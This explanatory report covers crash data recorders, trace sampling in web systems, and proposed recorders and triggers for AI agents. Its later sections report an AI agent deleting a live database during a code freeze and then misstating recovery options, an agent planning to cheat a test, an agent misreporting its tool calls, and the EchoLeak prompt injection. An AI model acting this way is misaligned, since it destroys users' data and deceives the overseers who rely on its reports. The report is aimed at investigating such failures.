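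The experts did not agree on the amendments in April. Germany supported recording warnings and assistance systems over a longer period before a crash, because such systems already play a part in real accidents. The carmakers' association OICA supported the proposal but asked for more data, while an American manufacturers' group objected that an EDR was never meant to be a research tool. The United States asked for further work on what to record. The Netherlands promised a revised proposal for the October 2026 session.

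### Logging changes of control

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous steering by the driver. A car with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), a log that mainly shows whether the driver or the car was in control. It doesn't wait for a crash. In its original version, the regulation requires an entry for each of these occurrences:

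| Subject | What the system logs |
|---|---|
| Control | the system's activation, its deactivation, and how the driver deactivated it |
| Handover | a demand that the driver take over, and the reason for it |
| Driver's input | any reduction or suppression of the driver's steering or pedal commands |
| Danger | the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, and the start of a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop |
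| Collision | a detected collision, or a signal that the EDR's trigger has fired |
| Failure | a severe failure of the automated system or of the vehicle |

Each entry has a date and a time to the second, which takes so little space that the log can cover months of driving. A note in the regulation recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates with six months of use, or about 14 a day. When the log is full, new entries replace the oldest, so heavier use shortens the period it covers. A car that makes 50 entries a day would fill a log of that size in 50 days.

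Investigators can use the log to check a driver's claim that the car was steering when it left the road, which a conventional EDR may not let them do. They can look for the last activation and see whether anything ended it before the crash. They can also check whether the system demanded a handover and how many seconds the driver had to respond. They still need the EDR or another source for speed, braking and steering angle.

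A change of control is also an imperfect sign of danger. Most log entries come from drivers switching the system on or off in ordinary use. An automated car that overlooks a pedestrian may keep driving with no handover, no emergency manoeuvre and no detected collision. The log would record that the automated system was active but would not mark that minute as important. Changes of control have still attracted interest as a model for triggers in AI agents, because a program can log them without a physical sensor.

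In the summer of 2026, the UN was still deciding which working group should handle such logs. Its EDR group agreed in June to leave recorders for automated vehicles to the working group on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, had not yet said whether work on the DSSAD should move there too. In the United States, the vehicle technology group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for these logs, arguing that investigators need to know whether a human or the machine was driving.

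### False triggers, missed events and biased data

Researchers who study everyday driving face the same problem on a larger scale. They can't watch all the video from millions of trips, so they use triggers to find the parts worth watching. According to NHTSA, two such studies, the 100-Car study and the much larger SHRP 2, supplied the driving data behind the 20-second EDR window.

In the 100-Car study, software searched the recordings for signs such as speeding up or slowing down at 0.6 g or more, and drivers could press a button to mark an event. Reviewers then watched the video, discarded false alarms, and identified 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 lesser incidents. A threshold of 0.6 g catches most emergency stops, but also some hard braking by drivers in no danger. It misses a driver who looks at a phone, drifts out of the lane and steers gently back.

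False triggers are much easier to deal with than missed events. Suppose a million trips include 100 collisions, and a trigger fires in 80 of the collisions and on 1,000 trips where nothing happened. Only about 7% of its alarms are real, but reviewers can watch all 1,080 recordings and discard the false ones. The 20 missed collisions are scattered among almost 999,000 trips that nobody has a reason to watch, and someone viewing those trips at random would find about one collision in every 50,000.

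Missed events also bias the data if they differ from the recorded ones. When a car is braking at 0.9 g, an impact needs to add only 3.2 km/h to the change in speed to fire an EDR's trigger. For the 1,800 kg car and the 75 kg pedestrian, this lowers the impact speed needed from 200 km/h to about 80 km/h, if the whole impact falls within the interval. A driver who brakes hard before hitting a pedestrian is therefore more likely to leave a record than one who never brakes.

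A researcher who collected only those records would conclude that drivers usually notice pedestrians and brake, because the sample would leave out the drivers who noticed nothing. The records would also over-represent light cars, which lose more speed in the same collision. Collecting more records wouldn't correct either bias, because the same trigger would select them.

The study behind the 20-second window was partly exposed to this bias because its first stage used EDR records. NHTSA describes the result as applying to crashes "in which the EDR is triggered". Many crashes of the types studied are violent enough to fire the trigger, so the bias probably matters less there than it would in a study of pedestrian crashes. The driving studies in the second stage had recorded whole trips, so researchers could also look for slow drifts or ordinary approaches to intersections that no acceleration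 trigger would have saved.

A recorder that can't keep whole trips could still save a few moments at random, whether or not a trigger had fired. Most would show uneventful driving, but researchers could use them to estimate how often the trigger misses events and what kinds it misses. Neither the American EDR rule nor UN Regulation 160 requires such a sample.

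## How does software save the moments before a failure?

Companies that run large websites already save a random sample of ordinary activity, as a car's recorder could. One click in an online shop may pass through dozens of programs on different machines, including ones that check the login, check the stock and take the payment. Engineers call the click a request, and the linked record of everything these programs did to serve it a trace. A trace is made up of entries called spans, which show what each program did and how long it took. When a payment fails, engineers can follow the trace back to where the trouble began, which may be several machines away from the one that reported the error.

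Few companies can keep every trace. *Gleaner* (2026), a paper on choosing which ones to keep, puts the output of modern systems at terabytes a day. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, cite about a billion captured traces a day at Facebook, with several megabytes for each traced request, which would come to several petabytes a day.

### Choosing at the start or at the end

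The most common way to reduce the volume is head sampling. When a request arrives, the system decides at random whether to trace it and passes that decision along with the request, so that every program that handles it follows the same decision. Jaeger, an open-source tracing system, traces 0.1% of requests by default. Some large companies trace as few as 0.001%.

A random sample is good for measuring ordinary behaviour because it contains common and rare requests in roughly their true proportions. For the same reason it contains hardly any rare failures. If the system traces a share *p* of requests and a failure happens *k* times, then

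chance of at least one trace of the failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At a sampling rate of 0.1%, a failure that happens 100 times has a 9.5% chance of having at least one trace saved. It would have to happen about 700 times to have an even chance. Most of the saved traces are near-duplicates. In a test system that *Gleaner* describes, the busiest 24.3% of routes through the programs account for 82.3% of all traces.

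Tail sampling postpones the choice until the request has finished. Every program records every request and sends the data to a central collector, which assembles each trace and decides whether to keep it. According to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source tracing project, the collector can select, for example, traces that contain an error, traces of slow requests, or traces of requests that began in a newly installed program. Because the last span of a trace can arrive at an unpredictable time, the collector waits before deciding, by default for 30 seconds.

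Tail sampling finds rare failures, but a company has to transport every trace before discarding most of them. This takes about 100 times the collecting capacity of head sampling at 1%. VictoriaMetrics (2026), which makes monitoring software, points out that a business may have to pay to move all this data between regions or cloud providers, and then keep only 10%, 1% or even less of it.

Both methods keep or drop whole traces. Zhang and colleagues consider a trace with gaps of little use, because the missing part may be where the trouble started. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) disputes the all-or-nothing rule and proposes keeping selected spans from a trace. That saves space but still requires a rule for identifying the spans that matter.

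### How Hindsight collects a trace after the failure

Most of the overhead of tail sampling comes from sending and processing the data, while writing them to a machine's own memory adds little. Zhang and colleagues built Hindsight around this difference. Every machine records every request locally, but Hindsight collects a trace only after a symptom of trouble appears. The researchers call this retroactive sampling and compare it to a dash cam that saves the last hour of footage after a jolt. Hindsight also resembles a car's event data recorder (EDR), except that its data about one event may be spread across the memories of dozens of machines.

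Suppose a customer places an order and the payment program fails:

1. The order reaches the web server. Hindsight gives it an identification number, which travels with it from program to program.
2. Each program writes details of its work into a pool of memory on its own machine. The pool consists of small blocks, normally 32 kilobytes, and each block holds data from only one request at a time. A separate background program keeps an index of the blocks without reading what is in them.
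3. Each machine also notes the address of the machine that the order came from. The researchers call these markers breadcrumbs.
4. The payment program gets an error and fires a trigger with the order's identification number.
5. The background program on that machine passes the number to a central coordinator, which follows the breadcrumbs from machine to machine. Each machine it reaches sets aside its part of the trace so that new data can't replace it, much as an EDR locks the record of an airbag deployment.
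6. The machines send their parts to a collector, which joins them into one trace.

No trigger fires for most orders, so their trace data never leaves the machines. When a pool is about 80% full, the background program frees space by discarding data on the request that has gone longest without activity. It discards everything the machine holds on that request, because a partial trace would be nearly useless.

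Hindsight has built-in triggers for errors, unusual kinds of request, and measurements above a chosen percentile, such as a response slower than 99% of the others. Unlike a car's fixed 8 km/h threshold, the percentile trigger adjusts to recent measurements, so at the 99th percentile it fires for about one request in a hundred even when nothing is wrong. Engineers can also write their own triggers, or fire one at random when a request arrives to get an unbiased sample alongside the failures.

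A badly chosen trigger could flood the system, much as kerb bumps can fill an EDR's memory. Hindsight gives each trigger its own share of the capacity for sending data, so one that fires constantly can't use up the capacity of the others. If there is still too much to send, the machines drop some traces. They all rank requests by the same calculation from each trace's identification number, so they drop the same ones. If each machine chose for itself, they would drop parts of different traces and leave far more of them incomplete.

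### Saving the requests that got in the way

A request sometimes shows a symptom that another request caused. A customer may wait at a supermarket checkout because somebody ahead has a full trolley, and a record of the waiting customer's own shopping would not explain the delay. Computer systems have many such queues. To explain this kind of delay, engineers need lateral traces, which are saved records of other requests that interacted with the failing one.

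Hindsight can keep a running list of the last few requests to pass through a queue. When the trigger fires, it passes on the whole list, and the coordinator collects the traces of all those requests. Head sampling at 0.1% would have a 1 in 10³³ chance of tracing one particular request and the ten before it. Tail sampling has trouble too, because large systems divide traces among many collectors, and the collector that holds the slow request may not hold the ones that delayed it.

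Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Hadoop Distributed File System, which stores files across many machines. They ran a steady stream of small reads and set a trigger to fire when a request waited exceptionally long in the central machine's queue. The trigger would save the traces of the ten requests that had left the queue before that one. They then added a burst of ten resource-intensive requests to create files. An ordinary read got stuck behind the first of these and fired the trigger. Hindsight saved the traces of all ten file-creation requests, along with 17 others that had not caused the delay. It also caught several slowdowns that the researchers had not planned, which were caused by automatic memory clean-up.

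### What the tests measured

The largest test imitated part of the systems of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, with 93 small services on a cluster of 544 processor cores. The researchers marked 1% of requests as the ones worth keeping and compared three ways of capturing them:

| Method | Marked requests captured whole | Most network traffic | Loss of peak capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | about 1% | 1.4 MB/s | almost none |
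| Tail sampling | nearly all at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s | 14% |
| Hindsight | 99% to 100% at every load | 2.6 MB/s | less than 3.5% |

Tail sampling got worse under load because the collector couldn't keep up and the programs began to drop spans. At peak load, tail sampling captured fewer whole traces of the marked requests than head sampling did. When the researchers made the programs wait for the collector, more traces were captured, but the system's peak capacity fell by 42%. A company with enough collectors could avoid much of this loss, so the percentages describe one installation. Adding collectors wouldn't remove the difference in network traffic, because tail sampling has to send every span to them.

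Hindsight's result of 99% or more measures only how well it collects a trace after a trigger fires. The researchers chose the marked requests at random as they finished, and the test program fired the trigger itself, so the test did not involve recognising a failure.

Smaller tests did include recognizing the faults. In a model of a social network, the researchers made one program produce errors at a rate that rose from 1% to 10%. Hindsight captured every failing request until the number exceeded its sending limit, and then as many as the limit allowed. In another run, they slowed a tenth of the requests by 20 to 30 milliseconds, and the percentile trigger picked out the slow ones. But the researchers had planted these faults and chosen triggers to match them. The same triggers would catch an unexpected fault only if it also produced an error or a delay.

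The coordinator has to reach every machine before any of them discards its part of the data. In normal operation it followed all the breadcrumbs in less than 13 milliseconds. With a deliberately faulty trigger firing on half of all requests, it took at most 86 milliseconds, which is consistent with the paper's claim of capture within 100 milliseconds of a symptom. The machines can send the data to the collector more slowly, because they have already set it aside.

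### When the trigger comes too late

If the trigger fires too late, the data is already gone, as with a cockpit voice recorder (CVR). The researchers call the retention window the event horizon. They measured it by deliberately delaying the trigger and counting how many traces were still complete.

With a memory pool of 10 megabytes per machine, a delay of half a second left 58% of the traces whole, and 0.6 seconds left less than 20%. These figures fit a data rate of about 15 megabytes a second. Because the background program starts to discard data when the pool is 80% full, about 8 of the 10 megabytes are usable:

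window = 8 MB ÷ 15 MB/s = 0.53 seconds.

The same rate gives windows for larger pools that agree fairly well with the paper:

| Pool | Calculated window | Findings in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 0.53 seconds | 58% whole after 0.5 seconds, under 20% after 0.6 |
| 100 MB | 5.3 seconds | over 90% whole after up to 3 seconds, under 20% after 6.4 |
| 1 GB | 53 seconds | the researchers' estimate is about a minute |

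Hindsight normally keeps one gigabyte of trace data. A one-minute window is long enough for a trigger that fires within milliseconds, but too short if an engineer has to notice the problem first. The window can be much shorter at peak load. In a test where two services only passed requests along, Hindsight generated 330 megabytes of trace data a second, and the window shrank to 5.2 seconds.

A burst of error messages can also shorten the period the buffer covers. Microsoft's *Understanding Trace Horizons*, part of a proposal for similar recorders, suggests filtering out repetitive messages or replacing them with a count, but it's hard to predict which messages will repeat during a failure.

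A trace is also complete only if every machine still holds its part when the trigger fires. Suppose a request passes through three machines with windows of 60, 40 and 5 seconds, and the trigger fires after 10 seconds. The first two machines still hold their parts, but the third has discarded its part, which leaves a gap in the trace. More memory on the third machine, the busiest, would help most. Hindsight can also lengthen the window by tracing fewer requests. Tracing half of them doubles the window, but then half of the failures leave no trace.

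Storing data on disk is a cheaper way to lengthen the window. In 2026 VictoriaMetrics presented a prototype, based on the idea behind Hindsight, that stores full spans in a queue on each machine's disk, for example for one minute. Each machine sends a central server only 33 bytes per span, containing the identification number, the start and end times, and a status code. The server uses these to select which traces to keep. In the company's own benchmark, this reduced network traffic by 70% compared with tail sampling, and used 1.7 gigabytes of disk space while saving 4 gigabytes of memory. Those few fields are enough to identify slow or failed requests, but if the selection depends on everything in the span, the machines have to send everything, and most of the saving disappears.

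Even a prompt trigger can't save data that the failure destroys. If a program crashes, Hindsight can still collect its trace, because the separate background program can read the memory that holds it. If the whole machine fails, the data are lost. Hindsight has no equivalent of the capacitors that a car's EDR has for that situation.

### The flight recorders in Java and Go

Engineers don't need a system like Hindsight to save the moments before a failure in a single program, because two common programming languages include a recorder that does this. Both are named after the flight recorders in aircraft.

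*JEP 328* (Grönlund and Gahlin, 2017) describes Java's version, which records events such as memory clean-up, file access and errors. Each thread (a line of work that a program runs alongside others) first writes to its own small buffer. Full buffers go into a shared loop buffer, and Java either discards the oldest data or moves it to disk. The designers aimed to slow programs down by no more than 1% on a standard test. To save space, Java ignores some short events. By default, for example, it records a thread's wait for a shared resource only if it lasts more than 10 milliseconds.

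Oracle's *Flight Recorder* gives the example of a recording that always holds the last six hours, so a person who notices a problem after lunch can still save the morning's record. Java writes the recording to a file when somebody asks for it or when a condition set by an engineer is met. Java's source code, in a reference published by SAP, also contains an emergency routine that writes out the data when Java crashes or runs out of memory.

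Go's recorder covers a much shorter period, holding only the last few seconds of detailed activity and writing them out when the program triggers a save. *Flight Recorder in Go 1.25* (Amedee and Knyszek, 2025) uses the example of a small web server for a guessing game, which usually answers within microseconds but sometimes takes more than 100 milliseconds. Amedee and Knyszek added a line of code that saves the buffer whenever an answer takes longer than 100 milliseconds. The saved record had a gap of about 100 milliseconds with no activity, followed by a burst of activity that all led back to one task. Once a minute, this task sent a report to another server and blocked every player's guess until the report had gone through.

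An engineer who had started recording after the first slow answer would have had to wait for another one. But the example saves only the first slow answer and then switches the recorder off, so a later delay with a different cause would not be recorded.

Amedee and Knyszek recommend a window about twice as long as the event, such as 10 seconds for a request that fails after 5. A busy program produces about 10 megabytes of data a second, so a 10-second window takes about 100 megabytes of memory. The engineer sets both a minimum window and a maximum size, and the size limit takes precedence if they conflict, according to a comment in Go's source code. In the guessing game, the minimum window is 200 milliseconds, but the maximum size is only about one megabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, one megabyte would hold roughly 100 milliseconds, half the minimum.

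### Which agent failures would fit

Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to problems that a program can detect and whose effects appear shortly after their causes. This is reasonable for web services, where a request often lasts less than a second and many failures produce an error code or a delay. Some failures of AI agents are similar. When a tool crashes, the program that called it receives an error at once. When an agent tries to open a file without permission, the operating system refuses and returns an "access denied" error. If a tool never responds, the call reaches a time limit. In each case, ordinary software can fire a trigger within seconds without understanding what the agent was trying to do.

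The cause of an error may come long before the error itself. An agent might try to open a forbidden file because of an instruction on a web page it read an hour earlier. If the recorder treats each tool call as a separate trace, it will probably have discarded the page by then. If it treats the whole task as one trace, Hindsight's method of discarding the least active request helps, because a task that keeps writing stays in memory as long as there is room. But a task that waits overnight for approval would be among the first discarded.

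A plausible but wrong action doesn't fit the restriction. Suppose an agent that handles refunds confuses two customers with the same surname and pays the wrong one. The payment program accepts the account number and the bank confirms the transfer. Every status code indicates success, and nothing takes unusually long. With a one-minute window, the record is gone by the time the right customer complains a week later.

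The trace might still reveal the mistake, since it would contain both customers' names and account numbers. For that to trigger a save, a second program would have to read the trace and recognise the mix-up before the data expired. It would need much more than the 33 bytes that are enough to spot a slow request. Either every machine would have to run such a program, or the machines would have to send it the full text of every task, which would bring back much of the overhead that retroactive sampling was meant to avoid.

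## What could trigger a recorder for an AI agent?

A car's event data recorder (EDR) needs a trigger because its memory is tiny, and a large website needs one because it produces terabytes of traces a day. An AI agent produces far less data than such a website, so its operator can usually record all of the agent's text and needs triggers mainly to choose which records to keep longer, copy in more detail or show to a reviewer.

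### How much data an agent produces

At each step of an agent's run, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, and the tool returns a result. According to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a paper on finding faults in agents from their traces, a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in one example. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a single coding task would probably involve dozens of file reads, shell commands and reasoning steps, and processing a loan application would involve perhaps hundreds of calls to other programs.

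For a rough estimate, suppose an agent takes a step every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour, and each step adds 10 kilobytes of new text, about 1,700 words. The other rows of the table are based on similar guesses.

| What the recorder stores | Assumptions | Size of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each new piece of text, once | 240 steps of 10 KB | 2.4 MB |
| The full input of every model call | it grows by 10 KB a step | 289 MB |
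| A screenshot at every step | 240 images of 500 KB | 120 MB |
| Only the changes to files | 50 edits of 5 KB | 0.25 MB |
| A copy of the whole project after every edit | 50 copies of 200 MB | 10,000 MB |

The second row is large because agent software usually sends the model the whole conversation so far, called the context, at every step. With *n* steps that each add *s* kilobytes,

text sent = *s* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 = 10 × 240 × 241 ÷ 2 = 289,200 KB.

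A recorder that stores every call in full therefore keeps the text of the first step 240 times. Vispute and Kadam (2026) point out in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* that the checkpoints from which an agent can resume after a fault also repeat everything that came before. A recorder can avoid this repetition by storing each piece of text once and listing which pieces went into each call.

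At 2.4 megabytes an hour, one gigabyte holds more than 400 hours of an agent's text. In Hindsight, the retroactive sampling system for web services, the same amount of memory holds about a minute of data. A company with 1,000 agents working round the clock would produce about 58 gigabytes a day. Storing one day's logs for a month would cost little more than a dollar, at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Agents that read long documents might produce ten times as much text, which would still be cheap to store.

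An hour of log text comes to about 400,000 words, which would take a person about 27 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Screenshots and copies of files quickly take up storage, so an operator might save only those from just before and after a trigger.

Some customers don't allow their data to stay on a provider's servers. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the companies store nothing by default. A recorder that works like a car's EDR could be a compromise for these customers. It would hold the last hour of the agent's activity in temporary memory and save it only if a trigger fired, provided the customer had agreed to that exception.

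### Two recorders that run continuously

Two proposals from 2026 take the continuous approach. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a program that writes an entry for every tool call that passes through it. The entry has eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the safety rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
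- its effects
- the sources the agent had consulted, and whether it was working on a test system or a live one
- the version of the software
- the agent that delegated the action, if there was one

Each entry also contains a short code computed from the previous entry. If somebody alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the code stored in the next entry. The recorder also computes one code for each batch of entries and publishes it on a blockchain, where the agent's operator can't change it. This matters when the operator is a party to the dispute, as Tesla was in the Benavides case.

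The prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. In tests with up to 10,000 artificial entries, each entry typically added about 48 microseconds and took 512 bytes to store. The prototype detected every alteration, deletion and reordering that the researchers planted, and every attempt to present a second version of the history. The researchers also ran it on five real traces from a coding agent, but these contained only 38 actions in total.

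At 512 bytes per step, an hour of work would take up 123 kilobytes, much less than the estimate of 2.4 megabytes. The difference is partly because the recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, and probably also because the artificial entries contained little text.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested how easily an investigator could find a particular safety check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the field for safety rules returned only the relevant entry. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the failure and written the searches themselves.

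If an action bypasses the recorder in this design, the log has no entry for it and may not reveal the gap. More storage wouldn't fix this weakness. The researchers propose running the recorder on secure hardware that can prove nobody has modified it, but they haven't built this.

The other proposal, NovaFabric, is an open-source program that records a whole run in a folder of files and then signs the folder. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), published in September, reports an evaluation in which the program captured every expected call to a model and every expected call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. But overall, the recordings contained only about 65% of the evidence that ten test scenarios called for, because the program did not yet capture some kinds of event.

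NovaFabric can also rerun an agent with the recorded model responses instead of live ones. It completed only two of the ten test runs that used tools, because it couldn't yet supply the recorded tool results. An October technical report, also titled *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), describes a version that can supply them for some tools, but presents no new experiments.

The October report labels recording and replay on a single machine as working today, and the connections to agent frameworks and the version for large computer clusters as experimental. A setting meant to limit how much prompt text NovaFabric stores is only partly built, so the program currently keeps full prompts and responses whatever the operator chooses. Real-time monitoring and alerting are "not planned", so another program would have to read the log and fire any triggers.

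The published evaluations do not yet include an independent test of either recorder. However, the case for continuous recording doesn't depend on these two programs. A complete log lets investigators apply a new trigger to old data, as with the six-month loop that CSS Electronics sells for trucks. They can also decide afterwards how much of the lead-up they need.

### Six kinds of trigger

Even with a complete log, somebody has to decide which tasks deserve attention. The table lists signals that could make that choice.

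| Trigger | When it fires | Example | What it misses | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error or refused permission | when the tool or the agent's software returns the error or refusal | an agent tries to open a payroll file | wrong actions that succeed | error triggers are common in web services; some agent software logs refusals |
| Risky class of action | before the action runs | deleting data, making a payment, using a password, posting publicly | harm from actions outside the listed classes | proposed as a reason to keep logs longer |
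| Change of state | when an agent hands over to a person, creates a sub-agent or shortens its context | a summary leaves out a user's instruction | mistakes made while the state stays the same | agent software logs some of these changes; saving because of them is a proposal |
| Classifier flag | after a classifier has read the text | a request for help with fraud | failures the classifier can't recognise | in use |
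| Outside report | when somebody notices harm and reports it | a customer never receives a refund | harm that nobody notices or connects with the agent | in use |
| Random selection | at the start of a task | one task in 100 | most individual failures | common in web services |

Tool errors can trigger a recorder as easily for agents as for web services. Using refusals as triggers requires software that checks permissions before it carries out a tool call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that does this and logs each permission decision as an event. A refusal can be an early sign of an attack, for instance when an agent tries to open a payroll file because of a hidden instruction on a web page. But an agent with too much access will rarely be refused.

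A trigger based on a class of action can fire before the action happens, because the tool call passes through the agent's software first. A crash recorder's trigger fires only after the impact has begun. An agent's recorder could copy a database before the agent deletes it, providing a backup as well as evidence. Jin and colleagues count deleting, overwriting, sending and publishing among the side effects that may be irreversible. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent helps with financial decisions, has access to accounts for online purchases or views weapon-related material, even if nobody has reported an incident.

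A trigger for deletions has to specify which deletions count. A coding agent may delete temporary files all day, so a rule covering every deletion would fire constantly. Restricting the rule to live systems would remove most of these false triggers. But an agent could still empty a live database by writing and running a script, and the tool call would show only that it had run a script.

Vispute and Kadam suggest recording at several levels to catch such cases. One program logs messages between the agent and its tools, another logs each shell command before it runs, and a third watches for file changes. A fourth compares these logs with the agent's own account. In one deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal computing region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. Even these logs might not show a command that a script sent to a database on another machine, so the recorder should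 also keep a copy of the script.

A change of state could trigger the recorder, much as it adds an entry to the log that UN Regulation 157 requires for automated lane-keeping. For agents, the most useful trigger of this kind may be the shortening of the context. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the software typically replaces part of it with a summary. If a user said "don't email customers" in the first hour and the summary omits it, the agent may send emails in the third hour without any sign of an error. Investigators would need the original text, the summary and the context of the call that sent the emails.

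Traces in *When Agentic Executions Fail* include separate spans for safety checks and for work that one agent delegates to another, so a trigger could use these spans without new instrumentation. It would still miss a handover that should have happened but didn't, unless a rule specified when the agent had to ask for approval.

A recorder's trigger could be a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "probable fraud" and "nothing suspicious". According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic keeps a user's inputs and the model's outputs longer than usual if it detects a violation of its usage policies. But a classifier built to detect misuse may overlook an honest mistake, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

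Outside reports can reveal failures that no program detects, but they come late. Ezell and colleagues write that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the logs. Someone who receives another person's private data from an agent has no such ID, so the operator has to find the task from the time of the message and the address it went to. The log therefore needs to be searchable by both.

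Random selection is a poor way to catch a particular failure but a good way to check the other triggers. Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen tasks in which no trigger fired and find no failures. If 1% of such tasks were failures, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%.

The reviewers could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, assuming they recognise a failure when they read one. A rate just below 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 missed failures among a million tasks without a trigger.

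### What to save when a trigger fires

A text log often doesn't contain enough to explain a failure. Ezell and colleagues divide the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and information about tools.

They want logs from every component of the agent, because the fault may lie outside the model. An agent also contains scaffolding, the code that assembles prompts, passes on tool calls and returns the results. If a coding agent fails to fix a bug, the model may have overlooked the error message, or the scaffolding may never have passed the message on. To find out which happened, investigators have to compare the tool's output with the text that reached the model. Times and identification numbers for the session and each component help them match the logs.

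Researchers disagree about whether to save the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues include it and mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a test by skipping some of the checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers from logging it.

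A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrived at an action, so investigators can't rely on it as an explanation, but they can still check it against the tool calls. The objections to keeping it seem to be better reasons to restrict access to the text than to discard it, except where a contract forbids logging it.

System documentation includes the exact version of the model and scaffolding, records of recent changes to them, and settings such as the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). Investigators need these to rerun the task under the same conditions. Most of this information changes slowly, so a saved record can give only version numbers, as long as the company keeps the old versions.

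In 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues write that the public advisories describe what happened but not why Copilot complied. To find that out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences against such attacks.

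For each tool, the record should show its version, what it allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access and what errors occurred. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If an agent orders two printers instead of one, the text log may show that it added only one to the cart. A copy of the cart from before the task would show that another was already there.

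A log of browser snapshots has similar gaps. For example, it may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, points out that conventional tracing doesn't fully capture an agent's stored memories, changes in outside systems or messages between agents. A false note an agent stored in March might cause a failure in May, so the recorder should save the note with a reference to the task that produced it.

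The recorder should first save whichever of this information will disappear soonest. A web page or database may change within seconds, so the recorder should copy the relevant parts immediately, and before the action if the trigger allows it. It can lock the text log at the same moment and usually save documentation later.

The recorder needs to request other agents' records quickly, because their logs may have shorter retention windows. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats messages and handovers between agents as a separate level of logging, which a record of one agent's own tool calls doesn't provide. If agent A asks agent B to find a supplier and B returns a fraudulent one, A's log shows the answer but not the web page that misled B. The recorder therefore needs to follow the request from agent to agent, much as Hindsight follows breadcrumbs between machines.

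Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. One may change a price in a shared database just before another uses it to write an invoice. Finding the cause of an error in that invoice requires something like Hindsight's lateral traces, which here would be the records of every agent that recently changed the same data. If the other agent belongs to a different company, the recorder can only request its log, which that company may not have kept.

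### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software on request. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which the live system was supposed to stay unchanged. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to always show proposed changes before making them.

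In a post on 18 July, which appears in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that the deletion happened at the end of the previous day. He apparently discovered it when he came back to work. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of an article from The Register, quotes him asking whether Replit had deleted the database since his last session.

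When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands after database queries returned no results. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, couldn't recover the data. He tried one anyway, and reported on 19 July that it had worked.

The agent's replies are weak evidence about the cause. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking", but it produced this explanation afterwards in answer to a question, and it was wrong about the rollback. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

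The table assumes that the agent did run some empty queries and then a command that deleted the data. It also assumes that a loop buffer holds the text of the agent's last hour of work.

| Trigger | Would it have fired? | When? | What would the recorder have saved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | probably not, because an empty result and a completed deletion both count as successes | never | nothing |
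| Refused permission | no, because the agent had access to the database | never | nothing |
| Deletion of live data | yes, if the recorder recognised the command and its target | just before the command ran | the queries, the command and, with a database copy, the data |
| Request for human approval | apparently not, because the agent went ahead without asking | never | nothing |
| New sub-agent or shortened context | unclear from the published accounts | unclear | unclear |
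| Classifier flag | possibly, if the classifier compared the command with the freeze | shortly before or after the command | the same text, but the data only if the flag came first |
| Lemkin's complaint | yes | in his next session or later | the deletion, if the agent had done less than an hour's work since |
| Random selection of 1% of tasks | one chance in 100 | at the start of the task | the whole task |

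A trigger for deletions would have saved the most, but it would have needed a way to identify the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced only after the incident that development and live databases would be separated automatically. Without that separation, the trigger would have had to fire on deletions in every database. That would have been acceptable for saving text, which is small, but copying a large database each time might have been too expensive.

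The freeze was an instruction to the model, and no software enforced it. Lemkin complained on 20 July that there was no way to enforce a freeze in applications like Replit. If Replit's software had enforced it, the deletion command would have failed, the database would have survived, and the refused command could have triggered a recorder. A recorder could also have been set to trigger on any deletion during a freeze that lacked a recorded approval.

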